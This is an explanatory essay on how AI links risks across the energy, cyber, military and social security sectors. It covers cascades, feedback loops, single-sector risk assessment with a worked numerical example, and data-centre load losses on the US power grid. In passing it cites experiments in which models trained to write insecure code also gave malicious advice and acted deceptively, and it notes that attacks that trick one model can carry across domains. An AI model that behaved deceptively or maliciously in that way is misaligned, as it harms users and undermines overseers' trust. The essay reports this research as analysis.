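# AI and Global Security: How Risks and Benefits Interact Across Energy, Cyber, Military and Social Domains

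## Security sectors and the kinds of link between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects electricity supply, computer networks, armed forces and public life. Researchers in AI and global security study what this means for the safety of states and their people, and much of their work concerns how trouble or improvement in one area spreads to another. A storm that brings down power lines can cut off telephone service, and a quarrel over a monument can lead to an attack on a country's computer networks. Scholars of international relations use the word *sector* for an area of activity in which people can face threats to their security. There is a *link* between two sectors when a change in one alters the likelihood or harm of events in the other, or when both depend on the same thing.

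### How security came to have sectors

Through most of the Cold War, security scholars studied military force between states. Barry Buzan, a British theorist of international relations, thought this focus was too narrow. *Security According to Buzan* (Stone, 2009) quotes his 1991 definition of security as "the pursuit of freedom from threat", which is not limited to military threats. The definition treats survival as the bottom line but also includes a wider range of concerns about living conditions.

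*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) gives the fullest statement of the wider view. Its approach is known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where many of the School's members worked. It divides security into five sectors, and Olteanu (2024), in *The Copenhagen School’s widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*, summarises what is at stake in each: the survival of the state (military), the stability of governments and political systems (political), economic welfare (economic), a community's identity (societal) and the natural environment (environmental). Traditionalists objected that so broad a subject would lose all coherence. In response, the book set a test for what counts as a security issue. Someone with authority must present the issue as a threat to survival, and the audience must accept emergency measures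 against it, a process the School calls securitisation.

In Buzan's 1991 article, the sectors are "woven together in a strong web of linkage". Stone gives a simple example: a state's military strength depends on its budget, and so on its economy. The sectors are better understood as lenses for analysis than as separate parts of the world, though Albert and Buzan (2011), in *Securitization, sectors and functional differentiation*, later asked whether they might match real divisions in world society. An analyst who puts power stations and their control software in one "infrastructure" sector will count fewer links between sectors than one who keeps them separate, even though the physical connection is the same.

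The four domains in which AI now most visibly affects security (energy, cyber, military and social) only partly match the sectors that Buzan and colleagues listed long before chatbots became a concern. Military fits exactly. Energy has no sector of its own, since fuel prices belong to the economic sector, emissions to the environmental one, and the bombardment of a power station to the military one. The social domain differs from the societal sector, despite the similar name. *The Societal Sector*, Dandrifosse's summary of the relevant chapter, describes societal security as concerning communities that feel their identity is threatened. Public trust, the quality of information and people's willingness to accept a policy or a new technology are social matters in a looser sense, and half of them would fall under Buzan's political sector.

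The dispute over whether cyber is a separate sector is about its links to other sectors. The 1998 book discussed the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and infrastructure but did not add a cyber sector, because hacking had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, replied that this was no longer plausible and proposed a separate cyber sector. They pointed out that digital technology had become the backbone of modern armed forces, that governments were restricting internet access in the name of national culture, and that the United States had written a national strategy for cyberspace. Olteanu accepts that governments treat cyber threats as a security matter but rejects a separate sector for the opposite reason to the 1998 book, arguing that cyberattacks already threaten all five existing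 sectors and bring no distinct object of protection with them. In a 2018 interview that Olteanu cites, Buzan said there was "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors".

A separate cyber domain is more useful for tracing links, though Olteanu may well be right about classification. Without one, a software flaw that harms both a power company and a bank appears as unrelated entries in two lists. A separate energy domain is useful for the same reason, because almost everything else needs energy.

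### What AI does in the four domains

**Energy.** Grid operators use AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The data centres that train and run AI models also add to electricity demand, and utilities now have to plan for this *computational load*. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a grid in which software agents trade electricity with one another. The paper identifies herding and volatile prices as risks, based on constructed scenarios rather than an actual outage.

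**Cyber.** *Frontier AI*, the most capable current general-purpose models, can find software flaws and write code to exploit or repair them. By late 2026, these models often work as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Both attackers and defenders use them.

**Military.** Armed forces use AI to sort surveillance images, suggest targets and steer drones. Civilian models matter too. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) note that for years diplomats and academics discussed little besides military applications such as autonomous weapons. They add that releasing a highly capable model for anyone to download could change how countries compete in military AI.

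**Social.** People ask chatbots for information, advice and company, and recommendation algorithms pick much of what they watch and read. Generative tools have also made forgery easier. Boulanin and colleagues describe an AI-generated recording that surfaced in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were supposed to stay silent. In it, the pro-European candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate denied it, but the clip spread and a Russia-friendly rival won. Whether the recording decided the result is still in dispute, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved.

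One technology can appear in all four domains because of how companies build it. A foundation model is expensive to train but cheap to adapt, so a single model may end up summarising maintenance logs for a utility, checking code for a bank and sorting reports for an army. Any improvement or defect in the model reaches all of them within months. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, call this homogenisation and argue that the failures it produces are likely to be correlated. They cite experiments in which models that had gone wrong in one respect, such as writing insecure code, also tended to go wrong in unrelated ones, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. These experiments don't show how far correlated failure extends to deployed systems, which have their own safeguards and human checks. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks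 where an AI system works in a closed setting.

Most technology with a military use has a narrower range of applications than AI. Better radar, for example, helps air forces and airports but not political writers.

### Five kinds of link

The first kind of link is a *dependency*, in which one sector needs something that another supplies. The standard account comes from engineers who study *critical infrastructure*, systems such as power, water, communications and finance whose failure would seriously harm a society. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) wrote *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* with two recent American disruptions in mind, the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and the long power crisis in California. They divided dependencies into four types.

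| Type | What connects the two systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Goods or resources pass from one to the other | A water utility's pumps need electricity |
| Cyber | Data passes from one to the other | A water treatment plant runs on readings that a remote control system sends |
| Geographic | They stand close together | Cables and pipelines share a flood plain |
| Logical | Anything else, mostly human decisions, rules and markets | A political crisis raises one supplier's risks, and its customers pay more |

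Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that the last type has served as a catch-all for "human factors" and that few assessments include it. This is a serious gap in assessing the armed forces and the public, because many of their links to other sectors depend on people's decisions. They also describe a later scheme with a "societal" type, which covers the effect of an infrastructure failure on public opinion, confidence and fear.

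Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a dependency first-order when the supplier serves the user directly, and second-order when it serves something the user relies on. A household that cooks with electricity has a second-order dependency on whatever its power station needs to run, such as fuel, and may not know who supplies it. Engineers call it an interdependency when two systems depend on each other, as energy needs water for cooling and water needs energy for pumping.

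A *common cause* is one weakness or event that harms several sectors directly, without the harm passing from one to the next. Some geographic dependencies are of this kind. For example, an earthquake can break a bridge and the pipeline beside it without either break causing the other.

A *cascade* is an event in which a failure passes from one system to others through their dependencies, which exist even when nothing is failing. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* explains that cascades can grow so large because each failure weakens the system and makes the next one more likely. When one power line trips, for example, its current shifts to the others, which are then closer to tripping.

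A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the original change. Suppose a shock of size x hits one sector, passes through another and comes back multiplied by g, and that this repeats. The total effect is x(1 + g + g² + …), which equals x/(1 − g) if g lies between −1 and 1. This is twice the original shock when g is one half, and two thirds of it when g is minus one half. Electricity prices can produce a negative g, as when a shortage raises the price and large users cut back. If g reaches 1, the total effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Kolt and colleagues describe a loop involving AI, in which algorithms that predict house prices influence what people pay, and the new prices feed the next predictions.

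*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity of a conflict, or its spread into new domains. Unlike a cascade, it requires an opponent to choose the next step. After the Estonian government removed a Second World War memorial in 2007, Estonian public and private institutions came under large-scale digital attack. Commentators spoke of the first war in cyberspace, and, as Hansen and Nissenbaum relate, NATO declared the protection of information systems a crucial part of its military modernisation. A dispute about history and identity had spread into the cyber domain and then onto the agenda of a military alliance, without any shooting. Engineers use the similar term "escalating failure" for a breakdown in one system that worsens an independent breakdown in another, which needs no opponent.

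Any of the five kinds of link can carry good effects as well as bad ones. A *spillover benefit* is a security gain in one sector that comes from an improvement in another. For example, a more reliable power grid makes telephones more reliable, and one software repair can protect every industry that runs the software. Lewis and Petit want planners to map first- and second-order dependencies to find the investments that would strengthen the most sectors at once. Escalation also has a counterpart, since a concession in one domain can calm a conflict in another.

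### Links, coincidences and looser terms

Two harmful events in the same week are coincidental, not linked, if the second would have been just as likely and just as harmful without the first, and the two have no shared cause.

How often two kinds of trouble coincide helps show whether they are linked. In an invented example, heatwaves occupy two weeks in every hundred. In a heatwave week, the grid fails one time in five and hospitals overflow one time in two, and neither happens in other weeks. Grid failures then occur in 0.4% of weeks and hospital overflows in 1%. If the two were unrelated, they would fall in the same week about once in 480 years. Because heat causes both, they do so about once in ten years. An analyst who finds two kinds of trouble together much more often than chance would predict should look for a common cause, even if each event has a good local explanation.

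A long record without joint failures does not show that two systems are unconnected. *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a handbook chapter, recalls an American commission's warning that technical complexity could hide connections until a major failure exposed them. The chapter gives the August 2003 blackout, which hit parts of the United States and Ontario, as a dramatic example.

Three popular terms are easily confused with "link". *Systemic risk* began in finance, where it meant the possible collapse of a whole market. Darius and colleagues use it for anything that could harm a large part of society, from a sudden blackout to slow political polarisation. The term describes the size of the harm, not how it spreads, so a banking collapse can be systemic without affecting anything outside the economic sector. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of negative effects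 on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely ignores how risks cascade. This is a little harsh, as the definition also mentions effects that spread at scale along the chain of suppliers and users.

*Polycrisis* means several crises at once that make one another worse. The term doesn't specify how the crises are linked, so it works better as a general description of a period than as a finding. *Convergence* usually refers to technologies. The UK government's *Securing converged technologies* (2025), which draws on research with 20 specialists, uses it to describe how existing and emerging technologies combine, with risks and opportunities for cyber security. If combining technologies creates a new dependency or common cause between sectors, as it may well do, that dependency or common cause is the link to study.

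### Three test cases

**A heatwave strains a grid and a hospital system.** Air conditioners raise demand for electricity just as hot power lines lose capacity, and the heat also sends more people to hospital. Neither strain produces the other, so this is a common cause. But hospitals need power, so the grid's problems may add to theirs. Teaching material from Penn State recommends that planners look at the systems behind health care as parts of a larger whole, as well as analysing each one's weaknesses separately. If hospitals fare worse in hot weeks with a blackout than in equally hot weeks without one, there is a physical dependency as well as a common cause. The distinction affects what to buy, because generators help with the dependency but not with the extra patients.

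**Two industries run software with the same flaw.** Suppose a food warehouse and an electricity company use the same model of *industrial controller*, a small computer that operates machinery such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration. The shared flaw is also a common cause, and it links the two firms before anyone exploits it. This link fits Rinaldi's four types badly, because they work better for connections between systems than for resemblances. The controllers exchange no goods or data and may be on different continents, which leaves only the logical type. Calling the link logical because two managers chose the same supplier stretches the idea. If malicious code spread from the warehouse to the power company over a network, that would be a cascade, and cutting the network connection would stop it, but both firms would still have the flaw. It would be a coincidence if the firms found different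 faults in different software in the same month, with no shared component behind them.

The loss of mobile phones in a blackout is emergency planners' textbook dependency. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management, for instance, uses telecommunications' reliance on the power grid as its example of a one-way physical dependency. When the power fails and the phones follow, that is a one-step cascade, although it lacks the growing weakness that Dobson regards as characteristic of cascades. Batteries at the phone masts can delay the phone failure by some hours, which is a small form of *resilience*, the ability of a system or society to absorb a shock and recover. If the grid's repair crews rely on the same phones, the outage slows its own repair. The dependency then runs both ways and forms a feedback loop, which radios with their own power supply would break.

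## The argument that single-sector assessments miss risk

Suppose an energy ministry estimates how often the power grid will fail and what each failure will cost, and assumes throughout that the country is at peace and the telephones work. This is a *single-sector assessment*, an estimate of risk or benefit in one sector that takes conditions in the others as fixed. Many people who study AI and security think such estimates now leave out part of the danger. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

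1. Events in one sector can change the likelihood or harm of events in another.
2. AI adds links of this kind or strengthens old ones.
3. Single-sector assessments hold the other sectors fixed.
4. So single-sector assessments misjudge some risks.

The argument concludes that single-sector assessments misjudge risk. They can overestimate it as well as underestimate it, because some links between sectors reduce risk. Some of the premises have much better evidence than others, and the step from them to the conclusion is less simple than it looks, even though the conclusion sounds modest.

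### How often failures spread

Around 2010, experts commonly described cascades between infrastructures as potentially catastrophic, very hard to predict and increasingly likely, though they had almost no data. In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) studied news reports of incidents and found that cascades were not rare. The cascades followed a few one-way paths around energy and telecommunications, and most ended quickly. The researchers found no sign of a wide web of unknown dependencies, which in their view weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight.

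News reports are an uneven source because journalists may miss a failure that stays inside one company or never learn why a second system went down. A record of ordinary incidents is also weak evidence about extreme ones. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government describes a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, with a rapid "domino effect" on water, communications and transport. Both accounts can be right if most cascades stop early and a very few cause nearly all the damage.

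This kind of data doesn't cover links to armed forces and public opinion. The 2007 attacks on Estonia show that such links exist, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often similar disputes stay in the sector where they began.

### What AI changes

Cyber incidents, misinformation, military errors and infrastructure failures all happen without advanced AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore ask for evidence of how AI changes the likelihood, scale or speed of harm, the dependencies involved, or people's ability to control the harm in a particular setting.

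Shared models come closest to meeting this standard. Kolt and colleagues note that a weakness to one type of attack can extend across the domains that use a model, and even to different models with a similar architecture. An attacker who learns to trick a utility's model may therefore also be able to trick a bank's. They also give an example that is still hypothetical, in which AI systems control the water that cools data centres and those data centres run AI systems. One failure could then have far wider consequences than it would have in either place alone.

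The evidence from ordinary infrastructure is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers assessments that federal agencies wrote in early 2024. The agencies reported that their sectors used AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and saw more complex uses as a later step. At that time, then, AI was mostly strengthening links that automation had already made. The UK's 2026 register has new entries for digital failures and attacks on data infrastructure, but the government modelled one of them on the global IT outage of July 2024, which AI didn't cause.

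AI can also weaken the links that let a failure spread from one sector to another. The American agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, in categories that included forecasting and detecting unusual events. Both can give an operator time to contain a failure.

### What assessors hold fixed

A department or other public body owns each risk in the UK's register. Under the government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the owner assesses the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event. Although each risk has one owner, the government scores impact on seven dimensions, including essential services, security and international order, so the estimate for a power cut can include the loss of water and phone services. The argument that single-sector assessments miss risk applies better to the likelihood estimates, because the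 register's chart gives each risk one position and doesn't show how one event would change the likelihood of another.

British practice has been moving away from treating risks one at a time. The Royal Academy of Engineering (2023) reviewed the 2019 version of the assessment behind the national risk register and recommended a more joined-up approach that uses engineering techniques to explore interdependencies. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, and risk owners must now give evidence of how long-running problems such as AI and climate change make sudden events worse. The 87 risks form 3,741 pairs, so eight linked scenarios is a small number.

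The American assessments did not establish the level of risk even within a single sector, which was a more basic problem than holding other sectors fixed. An executive order of October 2023 gave lead agencies 90 days to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, and they delivered 17 assessments. GAO found that all 17 listed uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely the harms were, and none combined likelihood and harm into a level of risk. The agencies blamed the deadline, the lack of data and incomplete guidance. The Department of Homeland Security later revised its assessment template to include cross-sector risks, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

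An AI company's definition of catastrophic risk can exclude indirect harms. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy on when it may develop more capable models. The policy counted devastation as catastrophic only if it was "directly caused by an AI model" and would not have happened without one. This definition leaves out an arms race set off by AI, or AI-enhanced cyber weapons that bring down infrastructure in several countries. It also leaves out the slow accumulation of smaller harms, and groups of models that are each below the danger threshold but together exceed it. Kasirzadeh concedes that predicting long chains of indirect effects would be enormously complex, which may be why a company would want a narrower definition.

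### Why expected losses still add up

People often say that the total risk across linked sectors is greater than the sum of its parts. For expected loss this is false as a general statement, and Sienicki and Sienicki show why with a standard result from probability theory. Let Lᵢ be the loss in sector i over some period, and let E[ ] stand for the expected value, meaning the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Then

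E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

Expected losses can be added together even when the losses are strongly correlated, provided that they are in the same units and cover the same period, every expected value is finite, and no loss is counted twice. The UK risk register was not designed for such addition and would fail two of these conditions. The government assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. The score for a power cut can also include the loss of water, which has its own entry, so adding the two would overstate the total.

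The identity gives the correct total only if each E[Lᵢ] describes sector i as it behaves while connected to the others, and a figure from an isolated scenario may not do so. Sienicki and Sienicki write that isolated assessments can miss shared causes, overlapping harms, safeguards that fail across several sectors, and losses that change because sectors affect one another. They also give a more general formula for the expected total loss, E[g(X₁, …, Xₙ; D)], where Xᵢ is the disturbance in sector i, D describes the dependencies and the arrangements for responding, and g combines all of these into one total. If g merely adds separate losses, the formula reduces to the simple identity. But g can also make the loss from a joint disaster larger than the sum of its parts, or smaller if one sector helps to contain trouble in another.

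### A worked example

In an invented example, a grid failure has a 2% chance in any year and costs 100, while a military crisis has a 1% chance and costs 1,000. Two ministries working separately put their expected yearly losses at 2 and 10, for a total of 12.

Now suppose that a grid failure raises the chance of a crisis in the same year to 5%, perhaps because the government suspects sabotage. In the 98% of years without a grid failure, the chance of a crisis is still 1%. The overall chance of a crisis is then 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 1.08%, and the expected loss rises by less than 7%, to 2 + 10.8 = 12.8. But the chance of both events in the same year is now 0.1%, compared with 0.02% if they were independent. Both would be expected in the same year once in 1,000 years, five times as often as the separate assessments imply.

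The expected loss changes much more if the response breaks down. Suppose the two events together cause a loss of 5,000 instead of 1,100, because soldiers who would have helped restore power are on alert and commanders who need to calm the crisis have lost their communications. At a chance of 0.1%, the extra 3,900 adds 3.9 to the expected loss, bringing it to 16.7. Neither ministry's estimate includes this extra loss.

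Single-sector assessments can also undervalue prevention. The energy ministry believes that ending all grid failures would save 2 a year. It would actually save 6.7, because the only remaining expected loss would be the 10 from crises that start in other ways. A ministry that relied on its own figure would reject a repair programme costing 4 a year.

A common cause may leave the expected loss unchanged. Suppose that solar storms sometimes damage both power lines and early-warning satellites. If the overall chances stay at 2% and 1%, both events again coincide with a chance of 0.1%, and their losses add, the expected loss is still 12, as the ministries thought. A government that cares only about the average can ignore the storms, but one that must be able to pay for its worst year cannot, because a loss of 1,100 is five times as likely as it assumes.

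Some links between sectors lower the expected loss. If army engineers lend generators after a grid failure and cut the loss from 100 to 60, the total expected loss falls to 11.2, and an energy ministry that left out the army would overestimate its risk. This help is uncertain, because the army may not lend its generators in a crisis.

| Case | Chance of both events in one year | Expected yearly loss |
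|---|---|---|
| Two separate assessments | 0.02% | 12 |
| Grid failure raises the chance of crisis to 5% | 0.1% | 12.8 |
| The same, with a joint loss of 5,000 | 0.1% | 16.7 |
| Common cause, with the same overall chances | 0.1% | 12 |
| Army generators cut the cost of a grid failure to 60 | 0.02% | 11.2 |

If the defence ministry took its 1% figure from a long record of crises, that record already includes crises that followed grid failures. The true overall chance of a crisis is then 1%, however strong the link between the two, and the expected loss is 12 as long as the losses simply add. A single-sector estimate can therefore include the average effect of an old, stable link even if nobody knows the link exists. The estimate goes wrong when the link is newer than the record, so the argument depends most on the premise that AI adds or strengthens links, the premise with the least evidence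 so far.

### Simon and the empty world

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a good reason for ignoring most links. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from one cubicle to the next. After a few hours the temperature has evened out within each room, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

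Simon calls a system like this *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon thought that many natural and social systems work like this, and proposed an "empty world hypothesis", which holds that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. If so, a ministry can study its own sector alone over short periods, and over longer ones it needs only a single aggregate measure from each neighbouring sector.

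This is a strong argument against trying to map all 3,741 pairs, but it doesn't justify ignoring every link. Simon makes an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy and needs separate treatment. The incidents that van Eeten and colleagues studied suggest that energy and telecommunications hold a similar position among infrastructures. A follower of Simon might well accept a short list of links, starting with those of energy and telecommunications.

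A weak link can also matter if it could lead to a large loss. This differs from the building, where little heat passing through a wall means little effect on the next room. In the worked example, the link adds only 0.08 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crisis, which a modeller might round to zero. But together with the breakdown in response, it adds 4.7 to an expected loss of 12.

AI may also be weakening the separation between sectors. Simon expected connections in society to be loose partly because people can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many others they can deal with. A widely used AI model holds a great many at once. If AI agents act for firms in several sectors, the effects that Simon expected only in the long run could arrive within minutes. These are reasons to suspect that the links between sectors have tightened, but nobody has yet measured by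 how much.

*Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, goes further, calling Simon's view significantly incomplete because it leaves out later work on complex adaptive systems, whose parts adjust to one another. Kolt and colleagues, who write in that later tradition, still take their definition of a complex system from Simon. Simon was also less certain than his followers sometimes are. He allowed that important systems without this tidy structure might exist but go largely unnoticed, because people would find them too hard to observe and understand.

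### Testing a claim about a link

Critics also say that nobody can test the slogan "everything is connected," and they are right, but claims about particular links can be tested. In the example, the claim is that a crisis is more likely in a year with a grid failure than in a similar year without one, and evidence could show that it isn't. Van Eeten and colleagues tested the broader idea that a wide web of hidden dependencies links infrastructures, and the evidence went against it.

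Links between rare events are much harder to detect. Suppose researchers follow 100 countries for ten years and the invented figures apply to each. They would see about 20 grid failures. If the link is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those failures coincides with a military crisis, compared with 18% if there is no link. Ten years of good data from about half the world's countries could easily fail to show whether the link exists, and the technology would have changed by then.

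Researchers can test the steps in between by finding out whether officials suspected sabotage after past blackouts, how long military communications lasted, and what commanders do in exercises when the power fails. Sienicki and Sienicki say their general formula also needs evidence for the disturbances, the dependencies, the loss measure and the probabilities. Until someone supplies that evidence, a figure such as the 5% above is a guess, and so is any estimate built on it.

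### Who answers for a link

Single-sector assessment is practical because someone is responsible for each risk. In Britain that is usually a department, and in the United States every critical infrastructure sector has at least one lead agency. When a risk falls between two ministries, each can assume the other is dealing with it. Single-sector assessment also draws on specialists, who know things that generalists don't. The American agencies struggled to estimate likelihoods even in sectors they knew well, and cross-sector estimates in the same 90 days would have been harder.

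Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shared responsibility can produce effective checks when roles and powers are clear, but becomes a weakness when gaps between roles leave something important unassessed. One way to close the gaps is to leave each sector to its specialists and have a separate body compare their work. This is roughly what happened in the United States, where the agency that coordinates infrastructure security reviewed the sector assessments together after receiving them. But this method depends on the quality of the assessments, and a reviewer can't combine estimates that don't include likelihoods.

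### The cost of calling things security

Tracing links between sectors can also encourage securitisation, which is a political drawback. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver, who later co-wrote the 1998 book on sectors with Buzan, compares saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the word performs the act. People in power decide when to use the word, and can use it to claim special powers for their own ends. The word also brings to mind threats and defence and gives the state a leading role, which Wæver says is "not always an improvement", even for a real problem such as environmental damage. If the concept grows to cover every human need, it ends up "emptied of content".

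An analyst who shows that blackouts make military crises more likely may do some harm, because the finding could turn a local dispute over a power line or a data centre into a question of national defence, with secret evidence and fewer chances to object. Public debate could also become a defence question if officials begin to treat low trust in government as a military weakness.

One reply is that people can calculate a link between sectors without claiming emergency powers. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes risks by likelihood and impact, and the UK government publishes it for businesses and voluntary groups, although it is the public version of a classified assessment. Wæver also reserves the term "security problem" for developments that could undercut a state's political order and so change the terms of every other question, and few links between sectors would qualify.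 In the worked example, the link would justify spending up to 6.7 a year on preventing grid failures, when the energy ministry's own estimate justifies only 2, and parliament could approve the larger sum in an ordinary budget. Ministers may still prefer to speak of security because it makes the money easier to get.

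## Electricity: how AI and the power grid depend on each other

AI has always depended on the power grid to run its data centres. The grid now also depends on data centres, because some are so large that the network around them stays stable only if their equipment reacts mildly to small disturbances. Several times since 2024, that equipment has reacted too strongly.

AI companies want *firm* power, a supply they can count on at any hour, and they often want it sooner than anyone can provide it. In *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) point out that a developer can build a data centre in three years and sometimes much less. A new power source can take many years to start running after a utility decides to build it.

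### How much electricity computing uses

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or the output of about 55 large nuclear reactors. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 TWh.

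This demand is spread unevenly across regions, which world totals do not show. PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, which serves 67 million people. According to the trade magazine POWER, PJM has forecast that peak demand will rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for roughly 30 GW of the increase. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations in advance to be available in future years. The last two secured less capacity than it needs for reliable supply, and the latest fell short by about 6.8 GW. Forecasts like these are uncertain because developers propose more sites than they build, and PJM had already lowered parts of its outlook in January 2026.

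At a federal conference, a PJM director explained that data centres' near-constant power use also makes spring and autumn harder to manage (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference*, 2026). Demand was once low in those seasons, so owners could take power stations and lines out of service for repairs.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

At 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States and caused a lasting short circuit. The line's protection equipment cut the current at once, then tried to reconnect the line, as it normally does because most faults clear by themselves. Its settings allowed three attempts, staggered at each end of the line. The fault was still there every time, which led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. This account comes from NS Energy, a trade publication, which follows the incident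 review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the body that writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid.

Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection system cleared all of them correctly. But during each one, voltage in the area dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal, and nearby data centres reacted.

Servers tolerate such dips poorly, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply between the grid and the machines. In most designs, batteries take over instantly and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. Some sites use a heavy flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Many sites also have a control that moves the whole site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute, and it stays there until someone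 manually reconnects it.

About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Some 1,260 MW dropped off at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours. No utility had disconnected them. The power line was set to try reconnecting repeatedly, the data centres were set to treat three dips as a sign of serious trouble, and nobody had checked whether the two settings were compatible.

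Frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz (Hz) to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting some equipment that was holding it up. Neither level threatened the grid, but NERC was concerned about what would happen if a larger load were lost, or if so much load came back all at once.

### Why losing demand can destabilise a grid

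It may seem that a grid with less demand would be under less strain, and over an hour or so that is usually true. The difficulty is the first few seconds. A generator is a heavy spinning machine. Steam or water pushes it round, and the customers' demand acts as a drag on it. If demand vanishes, the drag falls while the push continues, so the machine speeds up, together with every other generator running in step with it. The grid's frequency follows their speed, and it rises at the rate

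df/dt = f₀ΔP / 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost demand in megawatts, and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines in megawatt-seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.5 million. A loss of 3,800 MW would then raise frequency by 0.076 Hz every second until power stations cut their output. On a grid with a tenth of that stored energy, the same loss would raise it by 0.76 Hz every second. Power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage if frequency climbs too far, and a grid that loses enough of them swings from too much power to too little.

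Voltage is a more local problem. Power lines absorb *reactive power*, the part of the flow that builds up magnetic fields and does no useful work, in proportion to the square of the current they carry. Utilities install capacitor banks to replace it. If the current suddenly halves, the lines absorb only a quarter as much reactive power, but the capacitors keep supplying nearly as much as before, so the voltage rises. High voltage can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

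Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had far less reason to prepare for a sudden drop in demand, because a steelworks or a city rarely switches off all at once.

### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The 2024 loss happened in the territory of Dominion Energy, the utility that supplies the dense clusters of data centres in northern Virginia. The area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025, and the third loss was much larger.

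Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) presented PJM's figures and Dominion's preliminary findings to PJM's operating committee. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. Protection equipment cleared each short circuit within a twentieth of a second, but data centres still disconnected 2,970 MW of load from the grid. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, this loss of load raised the voltage, which made more data centres switch to their own generators about a minute later, removing another 1,099 MW.

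Demand in Dominion's zone fell by more than a fifth, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. PJM puts the loss across its grid at about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind it has experienced. The two waves add up to slightly more than either total, and the preliminary figures do not show why. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and within 30 seconds the flow of surplus power from PJM into neighbouring grids rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW. PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant harm to reliability.

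The second wave was a feedback loop, because a loss of demand caused more loss of demand. It was about 37% as large as the first. If each further round had also been 37% as large as the one before, the total would have approached 4,700 MW. Instead, capacitor banks tripped and operators stepped in, which brought the voltage down. The 37% ratio is unlikely to be constant, because it depends on how many sites share similar settings and how close the voltage already is to their limits. Both could change as more data centres open in the same counties.

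The servers kept running throughout. A designer of data-centre power systems, writing in POWER, describes each switch to backup as a success for that building, and says that on 22 July "thousands of those small successes happened at once". The switches had a common cause, since one dip in voltage reached many buildings with similar protection. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the sites should have stayed connected through a fault that the grid had handled normally. Bernabeu compared them to wind and solar farms, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

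### How much of the load is AI

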